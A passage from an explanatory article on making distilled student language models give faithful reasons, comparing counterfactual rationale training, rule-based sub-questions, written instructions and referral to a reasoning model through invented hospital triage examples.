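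To stop the student from ignoring its rationales, Wang and colleagues added counterfactual training. For the woman with the aching jaw, an ordinary training example would contain the teacher's sentence about a possible heart attack, followed by "immediate". For the counterfactual example, the teacher defends "can wait", perhaps by noting that she walked in and has no chest pain. The student then learns to answer "can wait" after reading that defence. With $r$ and $y$ for the ordinary rationale and answer, and $r'$ and $y'$ for the counterfactual ones, the loss is

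$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(r, y \mid x) - \log P(y' \mid x, r').$$

The second term covers only the answer, so the student does not learn to write the bad defence. Since the same note $x$ leads to different answers in the two examples, the note alone no longer determines the answer.

A keyword tells the student which kind of example it is reading, so it could learn to follow the rationale only in counterfactual examples. The researchers' tests suggest that it also follows the rationale in ordinary ones. They replaced half the tokens in a student's rationale at random and measured how far its accuracy fell. For a student trained on human-written rationales, the drop was as small as 1.1%, so the rationales had almost no influence on its answers. Counterfactual training made the drop larger without noticeably reducing accuracy when the rationales were intact. Larger students were more accurate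 but less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without the rationale.

In this design, the student writes its rationale before its answer, so the rationale can influence the answer. Engineers need to test whether it does, and also what causes the student to write that rationale. Suppose a student writes "possible stroke" for a note with facial droop only when the note also mentions an ambulance. If an engineer deletes the mention of the ambulance but keeps the old rationale, the student still answers "immediate", and the test doesn't reveal the problem. If she lets the student write a new rationale for the edited note, it no longer writes "possible stroke", and its answer changes to "can wait". The answer follows the stated reason in both cases, but the mention of the ambulance determines which reason the student states.

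Newer methods mostly aim at better reasoning. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the teacher revises the student's own drafts, and a frozen model matched to the student scores how well each draft leads to the correct answer. This favours rationales that the student can use, but the teacher sees the correct answer when it repairs a draft that went wrong. *Finding the Evidence* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) concentrates training on points where the student is unsure how to continue and on the intermediate steps connected with them. This raised one small student's score on a hard mathematics contest from 2.08% to 4.58%. The paper uses "evidence" to mean steps in a derivation rather than facts in the input, and a higher score doesn't show that the answer depends on those steps. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) warns that students trained on a teacher's reasoning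 can learn to match its length without learning what the reasoning does.

The more the student writes, the more speed it loses. Almeida describes Jev as about 100 times faster than existing language models, but the text model in Jevals' support-ticket example took only about three times as long as Jev because it wrote just four short lines. By contrast, a full chain of thought made Xu and colleagues' networks about 100 times slower. An emergency department that sees a new patient every few minutes can easily wait two seconds for a short rationale, but a company that filters thousands of messages per second can't wait that long.

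### Several questions and a visible rule

Another approach leaves the student unchanged and splits the decision between the model and ordinary code, as TypeSafe AI recommends. When priorities shift, a developer can change a coefficient in the code instead of rewriting a prompt. In a refund example that AI Engineer describes, Jev estimates only whether the customer is asking for a refund, while code checks eligibility and applies the limit. *AI Decision Systems* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a larger example for Google's Gemini Decisions API, in which the model answers seven independent questions about a customer's request and code then applies fixed rules on return periods, prices and escalation. If a customer reports damage but the photo seems to show an intact product, the code sends the case to a specialist.

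A hospital could ask its fast model three yes-or-no questions about every triage note. Write $p_1$ for the probability of a sudden sign of stroke, $p_2$ for danger to breathing or circulation, and $p_3$ for a possible heart attack. The code computes

$$S = p_1 + p_2 + 0.8\,p_3$$

and returns "immediate" if $S$ is at least 0.7. $S$ is a score and not a probability, so it can exceed 1. With invented answers from the fast model, three patients get these results:

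| | Stroke patient, by ambulance | Same patient, walked in | Woman with aching jaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$, sign of stroke | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| $p_2$, breathing or circulation | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| $p_3$, possible heart attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| $S$ | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Result | immediate | not immediate | not immediate |

Anyone can read the whole rule and see that the first patient's priority came almost entirely from the stroke question, and that any $p_1$ of at least 0.58 would have been enough with his other two answers. A doctor who reviews the woman's case can see that the rule gives too little weight to heart attacks. Raising the coefficient from 0.8 to 1 raises her score to 0.75 and changes her result to "immediate", and the hospital can recalculate every past decision to see who else the change would affect.

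The ambulance still decides the second patient's result, even though the rule does not mention it, because $p_1$ falls from 0.96 to 0.55 when the same man walks in instead. Nothing in the code explains that fall. "The stroke score was high" is a faithful reason for the final result, but the engineer still has to edit notes to find out why the score was high.

Splitting the decision does make such faults easier to notice. Deciding whether a patient should be seen immediately takes judgement, but a nurse can read in the note that his face is drooping and his speech is slurred, so 0.55 is clearly too low. Narrow questions also need fewer edits to test, because few facts should affect each answer. Splitting works best with a model such as Jev, whose answers don't depend on the other questions in the request.

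However, a fixed list of questions leaves things out. A patient with a snake bite might get a low score on all three questions until his circulation began to fail. The hospital could add a fourth question, "Is there any other reason to see this patient immediately?", but that would bring back the broad, unexplained judgement that the rule was meant to replace. A single question also lets the model weigh unusual combinations of symptoms that no simple sum captures. The hospital should therefore compare both versions on past cases before giving up the single question.

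### Written instructions with every case

The teacher's reasoning can also become instructions that the student reads with each case. *Prompt-Level Distillation* (Badhe and Shah, 2026) does this without changing the student's weights. The teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, receives a training case with its correct label, explains the label, and turns the explanation into a general rule. The software groups similar rules and discards those that fit no group. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, merges each group into one instruction. The student then uses the instructions to answer the training cases, and Gemini 3 Pro revises the instructions to correct the student's mistakes.

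The table shows results for one student, Gemma-3 4B. The first two rows give macro F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one score per class, then averages those scores with equal weight. The last row gives accuracy.

| Task | No instructions | Fine-tuned on the teacher's reasoning | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: name the social category in a sentence | 57% | 89% | 90% |
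| Contract-NLI: does a contract support a claim? | 67% | 76% | 83% |
| LogiQA: logic problems | 67% | 67% | 70% |

The StereoSet task was only to label sentences from a collection of stereotypes as being about gender, race, profession or religion. Rules for this are easy to write, such as assigning job titles to "profession". Gemma gained much less on logic problems. Badhe and Shah acknowledge that their method may not suit tasks that need fresh computation for every case, which is consistent with single-pass models being weak at arithmetic. On contracts, Gemma with instructions outscored its teacher, which reached 77% without them.

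Gemma answers about 80 times faster than the teacher. The researchers measured the contract instructions at about 4,630 tokens using another student, Gemini 2 Flash. At Jev's price per input token, that many tokens would add about 19 cents per 1,000 decisions.

An expert can read all the instructions before anyone uses them. For instance, a lawyer might object to one contract rule that treats a ban on reverse engineering as "not mentioned" if certain keywords are missing, even if the contract forbids unauthorised use. A hospital could spot an instruction that gave less priority to patients who walk in.

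Badhe and Shah also say that the method allows "full human verification of logic" and that the student will follow the instructions faithfully, but they did not test whether it does. The instructions raised scores, so they must change some answers. But many answers would have been right without them, and for those the scores can't show whether the student applied a rule. The student also doesn't report which instruction it used.

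To test this, the engineer can change an instruction and leave the note alone. Suppose she tries three versions on the stroke patient who walked in, with these invented results:

| Instruction about sudden facial droop | Probability of "immediate" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| "Answer 'immediate', however the patient arrived." | 0.90 |
| "Answer 'can wait', however the patient arrived." | 0.86 |

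The student does not follow its instructions, although the first two rows alone suggest that it does. In the third row, the opposite instruction had almost the same effect. Apparently, mentioning facial droop made the symptom affect the student's decision more, but in the direction the student had already learned. The larger models in Delaunay's audit usually followed the planted rules, but those rules used code words with no medical meaning, so they did not conflict with what the models had learned about symptoms.

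### Speed, accuracy and what anyone can verify

The accuracy figures below come from different tasks and models, so they can't rank the methods.

| Method | Speed | Accuracy | Open to inspection | Still needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched attributions | Unchanged | 10–14 points higher on swapped backgrounds | Nothing about a single decision | Which facts the student uses |
| Rationale before the answer | One more pass per token | Similar to other distilled students | The text that precedes the answer | Whether the answer follows the text, and what caused the text |
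| Questions and a rule | Little change if the model answers them in parallel | Depends on the questions and the rule | Every step from the sub-answers to the result | What each sub-answer depends on |
| Written instructions | More input to read, no extra text to write | 3–33 points higher for Gemma | The instructions | Whether the student follows them |

For triage, the visible rule is probably the best place to start. Of the four methods, only this one guarantees a true reason for each result, though that reason doesn't explain the sub-answers themselves. The other methods can then improve the sub-answers. For example, the hospital could match attributions on the stroke question alone, or add an instruction to ignore how the patient arrived, and then use edited notes to check whether $p_1$ still falls for patients who walk in.

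### Referring doubtful cases to the reasoning model

A hospital can also let the reasoning model make some of the decisions. *SLM-default, LLM-fallback pattern with Agent Framework and Azure AI Foundry* (2025) describes trying a small model first on every request and using a large one only when the small one can't answer confidently. tianpan.co's *Abstain or Escalate* (2026) recommends two cut-offs, so that the system escalates moderately uncertain cases to a human reviewer and declines to answer only the most uncertain. A hospital can't decline to triage anyone, but it could refer moderately uncertain cases to the reasoning model and send the most uncertain straight to a doctor.

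For a referred patient, the reasoning model's chain of thought comes before the final decision, so it can help cause that decision, though like any chain of thought it may be incomplete. The reasons explain the reasoning model's decision but not the student's answer, so the software should record which model decided. It should also hide the student's answer from the reasoning model, which might otherwise just justify that answer.

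Referral also changes how to answer the family's question about the neighbour's car. Suppose the software sends the reasoning model every case in which the student's top probability is below 0.8. The stroke patient who came by ambulance got 0.94 for "immediate", so the student decided. If he had walked in, the student might have given "urgent" 0.55 and "immediate" 0.35. The case would then have gone to the reasoning model, which would probably have answered "immediate" because of the droop, so the hospital's decision would have been the same even though the student's answer depends on the ambulance. To explain the hospital's decisions, an engineer therefore has to send edited notes through the whole system, not only the student.

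The average delay is moderate if referrals are rare. If the student takes 0.1 seconds, the reasoning model takes 20 seconds, and the software refers one patient in ten, the average time per patient is 2.1 seconds, and nine patients in ten still get an answer in 0.1 seconds.

Mistakes that the student makes with high confidence are a bigger problem, because the software never refers them. In the earlier example, the student and the teacher disagreed about 110 of 1,000 patients. Suppose the software refers 100 patients, and 60 of them are among those 110. The other 50 disagreements are among the 900 confident decisions. If the hospital also had the reasoning model check a random 5% of those 900, it would find two or three of the 50. Over several months, these checks would show the engineer where the student is confidently wrong, but they would protect very few of the affected patients.
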